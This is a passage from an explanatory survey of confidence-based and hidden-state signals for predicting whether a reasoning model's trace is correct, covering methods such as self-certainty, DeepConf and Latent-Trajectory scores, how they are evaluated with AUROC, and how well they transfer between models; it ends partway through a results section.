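# Internal signals that predict whether a reasoning trace is correct, and whether they carry over between models

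## What is measured inside a reasoning model, and what it should predict

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace or simply a trace, before it gives an answer. The model picks each piece of text partly at random, so two traces for the same problem can diverge within a few lines and end in different answers. Anyone who has several traces needs a way to decide which to trust. They can read the traces, or they can reduce the numbers the model computed while writing each trace to a single score, called an internal signal. The second method requires access to the model's internals, so nearly all of the research uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters.

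Researchers want to know whether a score computed from a model's internal signals is higher for reasoning traces that end in the right answer. They also want to know whether a score that works on one model also works on another, which may have learned to reason differently.

### From hidden states to the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight reasoning model, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and 24 layers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model turns each token into a vector of 2,880 numbers and passes it through the layers in order. Each layer adjusts the vector using the vectors of earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state.

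After the last layer, a component called the prediction head converts the hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b generates more than 20,000 tokens on average before it answers. The model has 24 layers, so a trace of that length contains about 480,000 hidden states, or about 1.4 billion numbers.

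Some signals use only the model's next-token probabilities, and others use its hidden states. Token confidence is an example of the first kind. It is high if the model puts 0.97 on one candidate for the next token, and low if it spreads that probability over a dozen candidates. The last hidden state completely determines the probabilities, so the hidden states contain all the information in the probabilities and possibly more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using this dependence in training an open-weight model, by storing only last-layer hidden states and recomputing the logits from them when needed.

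### Choosing among several traces

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, is the usual way to use several traces. It returns the answer that the most traces reached. Best-of-N selection instead scores each of N traces and returns the answer from the highest-scoring one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats both as rules for reducing a finished pool of traces to one output.

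Rules for choosing an answer from several traces can disagree. Suppose that five traces end in the answers 204, 204, 204, 25 and 25, with respective scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6. Majority voting returns 204. Best-of-N selection returns 25, the answer from the highest-scoring trace. A weighted vote, which adds up the scores for each answer, also returns 25, by 1.5 to 1.2.

Majority voting relies on right answers agreeing and wrong answers differing. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this on Qwen3, Alibaba's open-weight model family, which lets users switch long reasoning on or off. On 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same problem were identical with probability 0.379 with reasoning off and 0.509 with it on. When wrong answers concentrate on one value, the vote can select that value.

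That seems to leave room for internal signals, though the same study gives reason not to expect too much from them. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote, and the weighted vote nearly always gave the same answer as the plain one. The test used eight traces per problem and did not cover methods that discard weak traces or select a single one.

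Best-of-N selection commonly gets its scores from a second model, either a reward model trained to grade solutions or a general language model acting as judge. This adds computation for every trace and introduces new errors. Hariri and colleagues note that judges favour answers by position and length, and that best-of-N selection can get worse as N grows, because a bigger pool is more likely to contain a flawed trace that the grader scores highly. The second model is also not always good at finding errors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on finding errors in written physics solutions without access to the right answer. The models' average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching flawed solutions and passing clean ones, was 0.637, where guessing gives 0.5. Qwen3-32B scored 0.528, and Anthropic's far stronger Fable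 5 scored 0.844.

An internal signal comes from computation the model has already done, so it adds little overhead. It can also score a single trace, sometimes before the trace is finished, which a vote cannot do. Large pools are still a problem, because choosing the highest-scoring of a thousand traces also favors traces whose scores are mistakenly high.

### What "reasoning quality" leaves out

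*Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi et al., 2025) defines the quality of a trace as the likelihood that it leads to a correct solution. Nearly all studies of internal signals use this definition in practice. For example, *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) labels each trace by comparing its final answer with the answer key. Software can easily do this for thousands of traces, but the label doesn't show whether the steps were sound.

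How much this matters depends on the task. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to hard physics questions, then used physicists and a debate between two language models to find where each solution first went wrong. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step. Most of these steps were harmless: eight were errors that the model repaired or made while exploring, seven concerned side claims, and seven were slips that did not affect the result. Only two solutions reached the correct answer by luck. In one, the model was asked whether a resonance frequency moves up or down when a violinist fits a mute, and it correctly answered "down" but wrongly gave the falling amplitude as the reason.

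In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines mathematical solutions that jump to the right answer after a derivation that does not lead there. When models had to answer such problems without any working, the right answer was often still among their top candidates, which suggests that they remembered it from the training data. A signal that only detected familiarity with a problem would therefore score well against labels based on final answers.

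Answer keys contain errors too. Yeadon and colleagues judged the official answer wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they checked closely.

### AUROC by hand

Studies mostly grade a signal by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the signal ranks a random correct trace above a random incorrect one. Take two correct traces with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones with scores of 0.7 and 0.3. That gives four pairs:

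| Correct trace | Incorrect trace | Right order? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | no |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tied pair would count as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking gives 0.5.

A signal with an AUROC of 0.3 is still useful, because incorrect traces tend to score higher and multiplying the scores by −1 gives an AUROC of 0.7. Althoubi fixed the direction of every signal in advance because the wrong sign turns an AUROC of 0.72 into 0.28. A researcher who flips the sign after seeing the labels has used those labels to choose the direction, and should check it on fresh data.

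The measure depends only on the order of the scores, and on which traces go into the pairs: pooled evaluation mixes traces from all problems, while within-problem evaluation compares only traces for the same one. Lucky answers also put a lid on it. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share $K$ of four-option questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Its accuracy is then $a = K + (1-K)/4$. No signal can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so those pairs count as coin flips, and the best possible AUROC is

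$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)/4}{a}$$

Althoubi calculated this ceiling for Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model with an accuracy of 0.386 on one such test. $K$ is 0.181, about 53% of the correct answers are lucky guesses, and the ceiling is 0.735. A signal based on agreement between answers had an AUROC of 0.605, which seems less weak compared with that ceiling than with 1. The ceiling is only a rough guide because real models do not guess evenly.

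Three benchmarks recur throughout the literature:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination: 30 problems in the 2025 set, each with a whole number as its answer.
- MATH-500: 500 competition mathematics problems with open-ended answers.
- GPQA Diamond: 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, with four options each.

These sets are small, and current models get most of the problems right. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a score of 90.9% on GPQA Diamond for an open-weight model released in September 2026. gpt-oss-120b, which is more than a year old, reaches 92.5% on AIME 2025 without tools. At that accuracy, five traces for each of the 30 AIME problems would give 150 traces with about 11 wrong, probably from a handful of problems. An AUROC computed from so few errors can vary widely by chance.

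### Training regimes and thinking modes

Differences in training are one reason why a signal might work on one reasoning model and fail on another. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. DeepSeek-R1 and the gpt-oss models learned to write long traces mainly in this way. In distillation, a model learns to imitate another model's traces, which moves its token probabilities towards those of the other model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which is often used in signal studies, was trained this way on the output of DeepSeek-R1. There is no strong reason to expect a given level of token confidence to mean the same thing after both kinds of training.

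Many models mix the two. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on curated traces, then added reinforcement learning to produce Phi-4-reasoning-plus. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained more than ten specialists with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then combined them into one model through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own text and learns to match the teachers' probabilities at each token. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training separate experts with reinforcement learning, merging their weights, and then applying supervised fine-tuning to produce its largest model.

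Models in the same family can be trained differently. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-32B went through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then a stage that fused thinking with direct answering, then more general reinforcement learning. The models from 0.6B to 14B were instead distilled from the flagships, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains, so findings about Qwen3-14B are findings about a distilled model.

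Thinking modes change how much a model reasons without changing its weights. In Qwen3, the software turns thinking off by inserting an empty thinking block at the start of the reply, and the model continues from there. In gpt-oss, a keyword in the instructions sets the reasoning effort. On AIME 2025 without tools, gpt-oss-120b scores 50.4% at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high.

| Models | How they learned to reason | Thinking modes |
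|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and 120b | Reinforcement learning | Low, medium, high |
| Qwen3-32B and 235B | Reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on mixed thinking and non-thinking data | On, off |
| Qwen3-0.6B to 14B | Distillation from the Qwen3 flagships | On, off |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Pro | Reinforcement learning of specialists, then distillation into one model | Non-think, Think High, Think Max |

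Effort settings are now common. Six of the 15 open-weight models covered in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) have one, including GLM 5.2 and Inkling. These settings are useful to researchers because they allow comparisons between two modes of one model with the training held fixed, which is almost never the case when comparing two models.

Comparing a model with thinking on and off compares more reasoning with less, because the model still reasons when thinking is off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-8B with thinking off still wrote 4,062 tokens per AIME 2024 problem, compared with 1,729 for an older Qwen model without a thinking mode. With thinking on, it wrote 11,395 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 24% to 63%. A language model acting as judge classified 92 to 100% of the outputs written with thinking off as containing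 some visible reasoning.

### Four things that can transfer

When a study reports that a signal transfers to another model, it can mean any of four things.

The formula is the easiest part to carry over between models. Anyone can compute average token confidence on any model that reveals its token probabilities, and a hidden-state formula on any open-weight model, but not on closed systems that don't expose their hidden states. The result still may not predict whether the new model's reasoning traces are correct.

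A signal's direction is whether a high score marks a correct trace or an incorrect one, and even this can depend on the thinking mode. Althoubi fitted a linear combination of six signals to predict correctness. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on the log-probability of the answer tokens was +0.129 with thinking off and −0.176 with it on. Althoubi interprets the change of sign to mean that, with thinking on, a more confident answer is more likely to be wrong. This is weaker evidence than an AUROC below 0.5 would be, because a weight can turn negative when the other five signals already carry the useful information. On Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes.

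A threshold is the cutoff above which a user accepts a trace. If another model scored each of the four traces in the AUROC example 0.3 lower, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but a cutoff of 0.65, which accepted two traces before, would accept none. Something similar happened when Althoubi fitted the six-signal combination on one model family and applied it to another. Five of the six AUROCs lay between 0.806 and 0.864, close to those within a family, but the probabilities transferred much less well. The combination fitted on Gemma-3 had an expected calibration error of 0.343 on Olmo-3, meaning that its predicted chances of being correct missed the actual rates by about 34 percentage points on average. One fitted on Olmo-3 itself missed by about 10 points.

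Of these signals, a trained probe is the hardest to carry over to another model. A probe is a small classifier learned from traces whose outcomes the researcher knows. It is often a list of weights, one for each number in a hidden state. A list of weights for the 2,880 numbers in gpt-oss-20b's hidden state can't be applied directly to a model whose hidden states have a different width. Even when the widths match, the 500th number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the 500th in another's unless the models share some of their training.

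## Token confidence: self-certainty and DeepConf

Methods that score a reasoning trace from next-token probabilities usually compute one number per token, average it over all or part of the trace, and use the result to pick a trace or weight a vote. They differ in how they measure confidence at each token and in which tokens they average over.

### Four ways to measure confidence at one token

The simplest measure is log-probability. For each token in a trace, take the logarithm of the probability the model gave it just before drawing it, and average over the $n$ tokens:

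$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i)$$

A value near 0 means that the model gave almost all the probability to each token it drew. Perplexity, another common measure, is the exponential of minus this average, so it ranks traces in the reverse order. Both measures depend only on the probabilities of the drawn tokens, so an unlikely draw from a confident distribution makes the trace look uncertain.

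Entropy uses the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Token entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Researchers negate it to get a confidence score.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed measuring how far the distribution is from uniform. Their self-certainty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, from the uniform distribution $U$ to the model's:

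$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p) = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\log\big(V\,p(v)\big)$$

$V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The score is 0 for a uniform distribution. When the model concentrates probability on a few tokens, the rest get tiny probabilities with very negative logarithms, which the minus sign turns into a high score. Every token has the same weight in this sum, so the thousands of unlikely tokens dominate it, whereas they hardly affect entropy.

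DeepConf, a method that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Deep Think with Confidence*, uses only the $k$ most likely candidates, with $k = 20$:

$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{(j)}$$

Here $p_{(j)}$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token. The *negative* mean log-probability measures confidence because 19 of the 20 terms belong to tokens other than the most likely one, and the more probability the model gives its top token, the less is left for the others.

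A toy vocabulary of four tokens shows how the measures behave (natural logarithms, $k = 4$):

| Measure | Peaked: 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | Flat: 0.25 each |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the top token | −0.03 | −1.39 |
| Entropy | 0.17 | 1.39 |
| Self-certainty | 2.08 | 0 |
| DeepConf's token confidence | 3.46 | 1.39 |

Entropy falls as the distribution becomes more peaked, and the other three rise. When $k$ covers the whole vocabulary, as it does here, token confidence is self-certainty plus the constant $\log V$, so both give the same ranking.

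With a real vocabulary, the cutoff at 20 tokens matters a little. The score is lowest, at $\log 20$ (about 3.0), when twenty candidates share the probability equally. A distribution spread evenly over all 201,088 tokens of gpt-oss would score 12.2, which would normally indicate high confidence. Models hardly ever produce a distribution that flat, so *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) limits the usual interpretation of the score to the regime DeepConf targets.

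### Self-certainty in best-of-N selection

Kang and colleagues first compared the measures on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that does not write long reasoning traces. They sampled 64 responses to each question in the LiveBench-Math benchmark and selected the one each measure ranked highest among the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. Accuracy kept improving up to 64 responses with self-certainty, but levelled off or fell after 16 with perplexity, entropy and the other measures.

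Length seems to be part of the reason. Longer responses tended to score better on the other measures, while self-certainty hardly varied with length. Many responses that never reached an answer also scored well on perplexity. Some of these had started repeating themselves, and a model repeating a sentence can predict the next token very well.

On its own, self-certainty was still worse than counting answers. With 64 samples per problem on MATH, a set of competition problems, it reached 56.7%, compared with 63.4% for majority voting and 49.1% for taking the first usable answer. Kang and colleagues therefore combined the two in a ranked vote, which they call Borda voting. They sort the $N$ traces by self-certainty and give the trace at rank $r$

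$$(N - r + 1)^p$$

votes for its answer. Setting $p = 0$ gives a plain majority vote, and a very large $p$ gives best-of-N selection.

Suppose five traces, ranked from most to least confident, give the answers 25, 25, 204, 204 and 204. With $p = 1$, the traces get 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, and 25 wins by 9 to 6. With $p = 0.3$, the votes are closer together, and 204 wins by 3.62 to 3.14. Only the order of the confidence scores matters, which helps when applying the method to a model whose scores are generally higher or lower.

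The gains were small. On MATH with 64 samples, the ranked vote reached 64.1% with $p = 1.2$, 0.7 points more than the plain vote. The best $p$ rose from 0.5 with 8 samples to 1.2 with 64. The researchers compared values of $p$ on the same problems used to measure the gain, so part of the gain may come from picking the best value. They also ran one trial on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using the middle difficulty level of MATH. Self-certainty alone scored 84.1%, majority voting 87.6% and the best ranked vote 88.1%.

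Self-certainty is more clearly useful for tasks where voting is impossible, such as writing code, because two programs that do the same thing rarely match character for character. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, choosing the program with the highest self-certainty beat greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, for both models tested.

Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, applied the score to single steps. Their method samples two, four or eight versions of the next reasoning step, keeps the most self-certain one and continues from there. On Qwen and Llama models of up to 3 billion parameters, this matched or beat majority voting in several comparisons with similar token budgets. Correct traces also had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones from the first steps onwards. But that comparison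 pooled traces from all problems, so the difference may arise partly because the models are more confident on easy problems. Other researchers have used self-certainty as a training reward.

### Which part of the trace DeepConf scores

An average over 20,000 tokens can hide a few hundred bad ones. DeepConf therefore averages token confidence over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens, and calls each window a group. A 20,000-token trace has about 18,000 overlapping groups. Fu and colleagues tested several ways to turn them into one score:

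- Bottom-10% confidence is the mean of the lowest tenth of the groups.
- Lowest-group confidence is the minimum over all groups.
- Tail confidence ignores the groups and averages the last 2,048 tokens.

Suppose each trace has only three groups, which don't overlap. One trace has group confidences of 14, 14 and 14, and another has 18, 18 and 6. Both average 14, but their lowest groups are 14 and 6. Tail confidence would also separate them, because the second trace drops at the end. If the second trace started low and recovered, with confidences of 6, 18 and 18, its lowest group would still be 6 but its tail would be 18. It would then rank below the first trace on lowest-group confidence and above it on tail confidence.

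Fu and colleagues argue that sharp drops in confidence mark places where reasoning breaks down, often around words such as "wait" and "however". In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) measured these drops in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Confidence fell sharply at these words and recovered over about 50 tokens, but the dip had the same shape in correct and incorrect traces. The only difference was that incorrect traces contained slightly more of these words, with 6.7 per thousand tokens on MATH-500 compared with 5.8 in correct traces.

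### Filtering finished traces

Offline DeepConf works on completed traces. It gives each trace a confidence score, keeps the top 10% or the top 90%, and takes a vote over their answers, weighted by confidence.

Fu and colleagues tested this on five models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-8B, which has the Qwen3-8B architecture but was trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. They generated a pool of 4,096 traces for each problem, drew 512 of them at random for each vote, and averaged the results over 64 draws. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond and four mathematics competitions with 30 problems each: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BRUMO 2025 and HMMT 2025. All figures below are percentages for votes with 512 traces.

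| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | Top 10% by tail confidence | Top 10% by lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 83.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 92.0 |

The best-known result is 99.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 91.8% for a single trace from the same model. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so the 2.9-point difference between 97.0% and 99.9% is less than one problem. The 99.9% is also the highest result among 25 combinations of score and filter tested on this model and benchmark, and the lowest was 96.9%. Averaging over 64 draws removes the luck of which traces enter the vote, but it cannot make up for the small number of problems.

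Averaged over 23 pairs of model and benchmark, majority voting scored 83.0%, as did weighting votes by mean confidence without dropping any traces. Keeping only the top 10% of traces raised accuracy to 84.4% when they were ranked by lowest-group confidence and to 84.5% when ranked by tail confidence. Ranking them by confidence in the first tenth of the trace lowered accuracy to 81.9%, so the useful information seems to come late in the trace.

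*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 512 traces on four models and the same four competitions. Majority voting averaged 69.2%, weighting by mean confidence 69.8%, and the top-10% tail filter 72.9%. These results suggest that the filter gives a modest improvement on average.

The average includes some large losses. The lowest-group filter at 10% raised accuracy in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and mathematics competition and lowered it in the other eight, by up to 4.7 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems where the model is confidently wrong and the filter removes the traces that had the right answer. On AIME 2025, the tail filter raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-8B by about 5 points and lowered that of Qwen3-8B by about 7, although the two models differ only in training. Each change amounts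 to one or two problems, so this is weak evidence about the effect of training, but it does show that a user can't assume the 10% setting will carry over from one model to another. Keeping the top 90% of traces is safer but changes very little. With lowest-group confidence, it averages 0.2 points above majority voting.

### Stopping traces early

The online form of DeepConf saves computation by abandoning weak traces before they finish. For each new problem, it works as follows:

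1. The model writes 16 warm-up traces in full, and DeepConf records the lowest-group confidence of each.
2. These scores set a threshold. The aggressive version, DeepConf-low, puts it where only the top 10% of the warm-up traces would pass. DeepConf-high lets 90% pass.
3. The model writes further traces one after another, and the software stops any trace as soon as the confidence of its current group falls below the threshold.
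4. Sampling ends when one answer holds at least 95% of the total vote weight, or when the number of traces reaches a limit such as 512.

Lowest-group confidence suits this purpose because a minimum cannot rise as a trace gets longer. Once one group falls below the threshold, the trace stays below it. The threshold is also set separately for each problem and model, so no fixed cutoff has to carry over between models.

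On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120b generated 84.7% fewer tokens with DeepConf-low than with a 512-trace majority vote, and its accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. Across all five models and the four competitions, the reduction in tokens ranged from 44% to 85%. Accuracy again fell in some cases, including from 82.5% to 78.1% for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025.

Much of the saving comes from the consensus rule in the last step, which has little to do with confidence. Qwen3-32B used 200 million tokens for a full majority vote on AIME 2024. With DeepConf-low, stopping weak traces early cut this to 140 million, and adding the consensus rule cut it to 66 million. With DeepConf-high, early stopping alone saved only 3%, and the consensus rule accounted for nearly all of the 56% total saving. A plain majority vote could also stop when 95% of the traces agree, so the fixed 512-trace vote is an easy baseline to beat.

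Mallappa compared early stopping with the simpler option of sampling fewer traces, in a simulation on the 1.5B distilled model with 16 traces per problem. On MATH-500, at half the full compute, sampling fewer traces scored 90.0% and the best confidence-based rule scored 88.4%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, all the confidence-based rules scored within 0.6 points of sampling fewer traces.

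### Is it just length?

Lowest-group confidence is the minimum over a trace's windows. This makes it convenient for early stopping but also ties it to length, because a longer trace has more windows and so more chances for one to be low. Mallappa tested how much this matters, using within-problem AUROC on 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems.

| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
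| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest-group confidence with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Preferring shorter traces did as well as the confidence score or better, and after a correction for length the score was at chance. Within single MATH-500 traces, lowest-group confidence fell by 0.74 on average as the scored part grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the order of the confidence values, the fall shrank to 0.15. This suggests that confidence drifts slowly over thousands of tokens, so a 2,048-token average doesn't smooth the drift away.

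Mallappa tested one small model on fairly easy problems, and many of the traces were shorter than a single window. Only 31 MATH-500 problems had both correct and incorrect traces, and Mallappa does not claim that the result holds for the larger models on which Fu and colleagues reported DeepConf's gains. But Fu and colleagues did not report a length baseline, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain comes from choosing shorter traces. Wang and colleagues found that their own confidence score kept its advantage over other voting methods when they split the traces into a short half and a long half.

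### Learning from the course of confidence

A fixed summary such as a minimum or a tail average may discard useful patterns. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* introduces NeuralConf, a small convolutional network that takes the last 2,048 token-confidence values of a trace, in order, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It does not use the question, the text, the hidden states or the answer. The researchers trained it on traces with known outcomes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using 600 questions from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, and science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They tested it on 300 others.

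NeuralConf had a higher AUROC than tail confidence at every input length, from the last 4 values to the last 2,048, and the AUROC generally rose as the input got longer. Windows near the end of a trace were more informative than earlier ones, which matches the weak results for early confidence in the DeepConf study. Both scores were much weaker predictors on ReClor, a multiple-choice reading test with tempting wrong options. They were only modestly above chance for the 1.5B model but did better with a 7B model.

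The effect on voting was far smaller. With 128 traces per question, the accuracies in percent were:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.3 | 94.7 | 81.7 |
| Tail confidence, top 90% | 93.7 | 94.7 | 82.0 |
| Tail confidence, top 10% | 92.3 | 93.7 | 74.7 |
| NeuralConf-weighted vote | 94.1 | 94.9 | 82.4 |

On 300 questions, NeuralConf gained about two correct answers on GSM8K, one on MATH and two on MMLU. The milder DeepConf filter changed the number of correct answers by at most one, while the aggressive filter reduced it by 21 on MMLU. The researchers attribute the losses to the size of the pool, since keeping 10% of 512 traces leaves about 51 votes, but 10% of 128 leaves only 13.

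The gains are similarly modest at other budgets and on other tasks. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) tested eight samples per GSM8K question on a model with half a billion parameters. At a sampling temperature of 1, majority voting scored 31.6%, self-certainty 32.2% and DeepConf 33.4%. Lowering the temperature to 0.6, which makes the model's choices less random, raised majority voting to 41.3%. For agents that carry out tasks on websites, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports 43.8% for the best DeepConf variant and 43.2% for majority voting.

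### How a good ranking can leave the vote unchanged

In a weighted vote, the number of traces behind each answer matters as much as their average score. *CITE* (2026), a paper on deciding when a vote has enough samples, gives the quantity that determines the winner in the long run, which can be written as

$$\mu_a = \Pr(\text{answer} = a)\times \mathbb{E}[\text{weight} \mid \text{answer} = a]$$

Suppose that 300 of 512 traces give the same wrong answer and 200 give the right one. Every right trace has a confidence of 17 and every wrong one has 16. The AUROC is a perfect 1, yet the wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 4,800 to 3,400. The right answer would win only if its traces had an average confidence above 24, or 1.5 times that of the wrong ones. Traces for the same problem rarely differ by nearly that much in average confidence. This explains why weighting by mean confidence made no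 difference to the DeepConf averages, and it fits Althoubi's finding that weighted votes almost always agreed with plain ones.

Filtering is more powerful because it changes how many votes each answer gets. In this example, the top 10% would contain only correct traces, so the correct answer would win. A filter can also overturn a correct majority when the wrong traces are more confident.

Wang and colleagues reduced the weight of the counts instead. They replaced the number of traces for each answer with its square root, which would lower the ratio needed in the example from 1.5 to about 1.22. Their score, which has more contrast, is mean confidence plus a large multiple of the rise in confidence from the first tenth of the trace to the last. This method reached 74.6% on their four models, compared with 69.2% for majority voting, a net gain of about 26 questions out of 480. The multiple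 was 3 for two of the models and 10 for the others, and setting it requires some problems with known answers. They left out Qwen3 because, they said, its training controls entropy and so disturbs the pattern.

Confidence scores often have little room to improve on majority voting. In Mallappa's MATH-500 sample, majority voting was right on 184 of 200 problems, and only one of the other 16 had a correct trace among its 16 attempts, so even a perfect confidence score could have added only that problem. On GSM8K, 21 of 300 problems had a correct trace but a wrong majority vote, yet no confidence score consistently improved the vote there either.

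Shared errors also limit the gain. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) filtered four pools of traces by mean log-probability before votes of 160 traces. Correct traces had a higher median score than incorrect ones in every pool. Three pools gained about half a point. The fourth, whose traces tended to make the same mistakes, improved in six settings, got worse in six and stayed the same in four.

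## Latent-Trajectory signals: how far and how directly hidden states move

Token confidence depends only on the last layer's hidden states. Vilas and colleagues proposed three scores, called Latent-Trajectory signals, that use the hidden states of every layer. If a trace is viewed as a path through the space of hidden states, the scores measure how far the hidden states move along it and how directly they reach its end.

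### From tokens to a path

The method reduces each trace to a short series of averages:

1. Cut the trace into $N$ consecutive segments of 500 tokens.
2. At each layer $l$, average the hidden states of all tokens in segment $n$. The result is one vector, $\tilde h_l^{(n)}$.
3. Subtract the first segment's vector from the last one's to get the drift vector, $u_l = \tilde h_l^{(N)} - \tilde h_l^{(1)}$.
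4. Subtract each segment's vector from the next one's to get the update vectors, $v_l^{(n)} = \tilde h_l^{(n)} - \tilde h_l^{(n-1)}$.
5. Compute each score at every layer and average over the $L$ layers.

Vilas and colleagues divided each trace into segments of 500 tokens, so a trace of 20,000 tokens becomes a path of 40 points at each layer. They chose this length because even the benchmark with the shortest traces averaged about 5,000 tokens per trace, which gives about ten points. Segments of 300 tokens produced equivalent results.

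Net Change is the length of the drift vector divided by the number of segments:

$$\text{Net Change} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\frac{\lVert u_l\rVert}{N}$$

Cumulative Change is the total length of the path:

$$\text{Cumulative Change} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\lVert v_l^{(n)}\rVert$$

Aligned Change is the average cosine of the angle between each update and the drift. The cosine is 1 for an update in the same direction as the drift, 0 for one at right angles to it and −1 for one in the opposite direction:

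$$\text{Aligned Change} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\frac{v_l^{(n)}\cdot u_l}{\lVert v_l^{(n)}\rVert\,\lVert u_l\rVert}$$

Here are two paths of four segments each, for a model with one layer and hidden states of only two numbers:

| Path | Net Change | Cumulative Change | Aligned Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (3,0) | 0.75 | 3 | 1 |
| (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (1,0) | 0.25 | 3 | 1/3 |

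Both paths have length 3. The first is a straight line, so its drift also has length 3, and 3/4 is 0.75. The second path goes one step right, one up and one back down, so its drift has length 1 and the three cosines are 1, 0 and 0. When all steps are equally long, as here, Aligned Change at a layer is the straight-line distance from start to end divided by the length of the path.

A threshold on Aligned Change could carry over to another model better than one on Net Change or Cumulative Change. Net Change and Cumulative Change are distances, so they are larger in models with larger hidden states, and layers with large hidden states dominate the average. Aligned Change always lies between −1 and 1 and gives every layer the same weight.

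### Results on three models

Vilas and colleagues tested the signals on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-14B with thinking on. They used GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and a route-finding task based on the travelling salesman problem, with 6 to 13 places to visit. Each model generated five traces per problem.

The mean AUROC over the nine combinations of model and benchmark was 0.71 for Net Change, 0.74 for Cumulative Change and 0.73 for Aligned Change, with a spread of 0.08 or 0.09 around each. Higher Net Change and Aligned Change went with correct answers, and higher Cumulative Change with incorrect ones, so the researchers reversed its sign. The individual AUROCs were:

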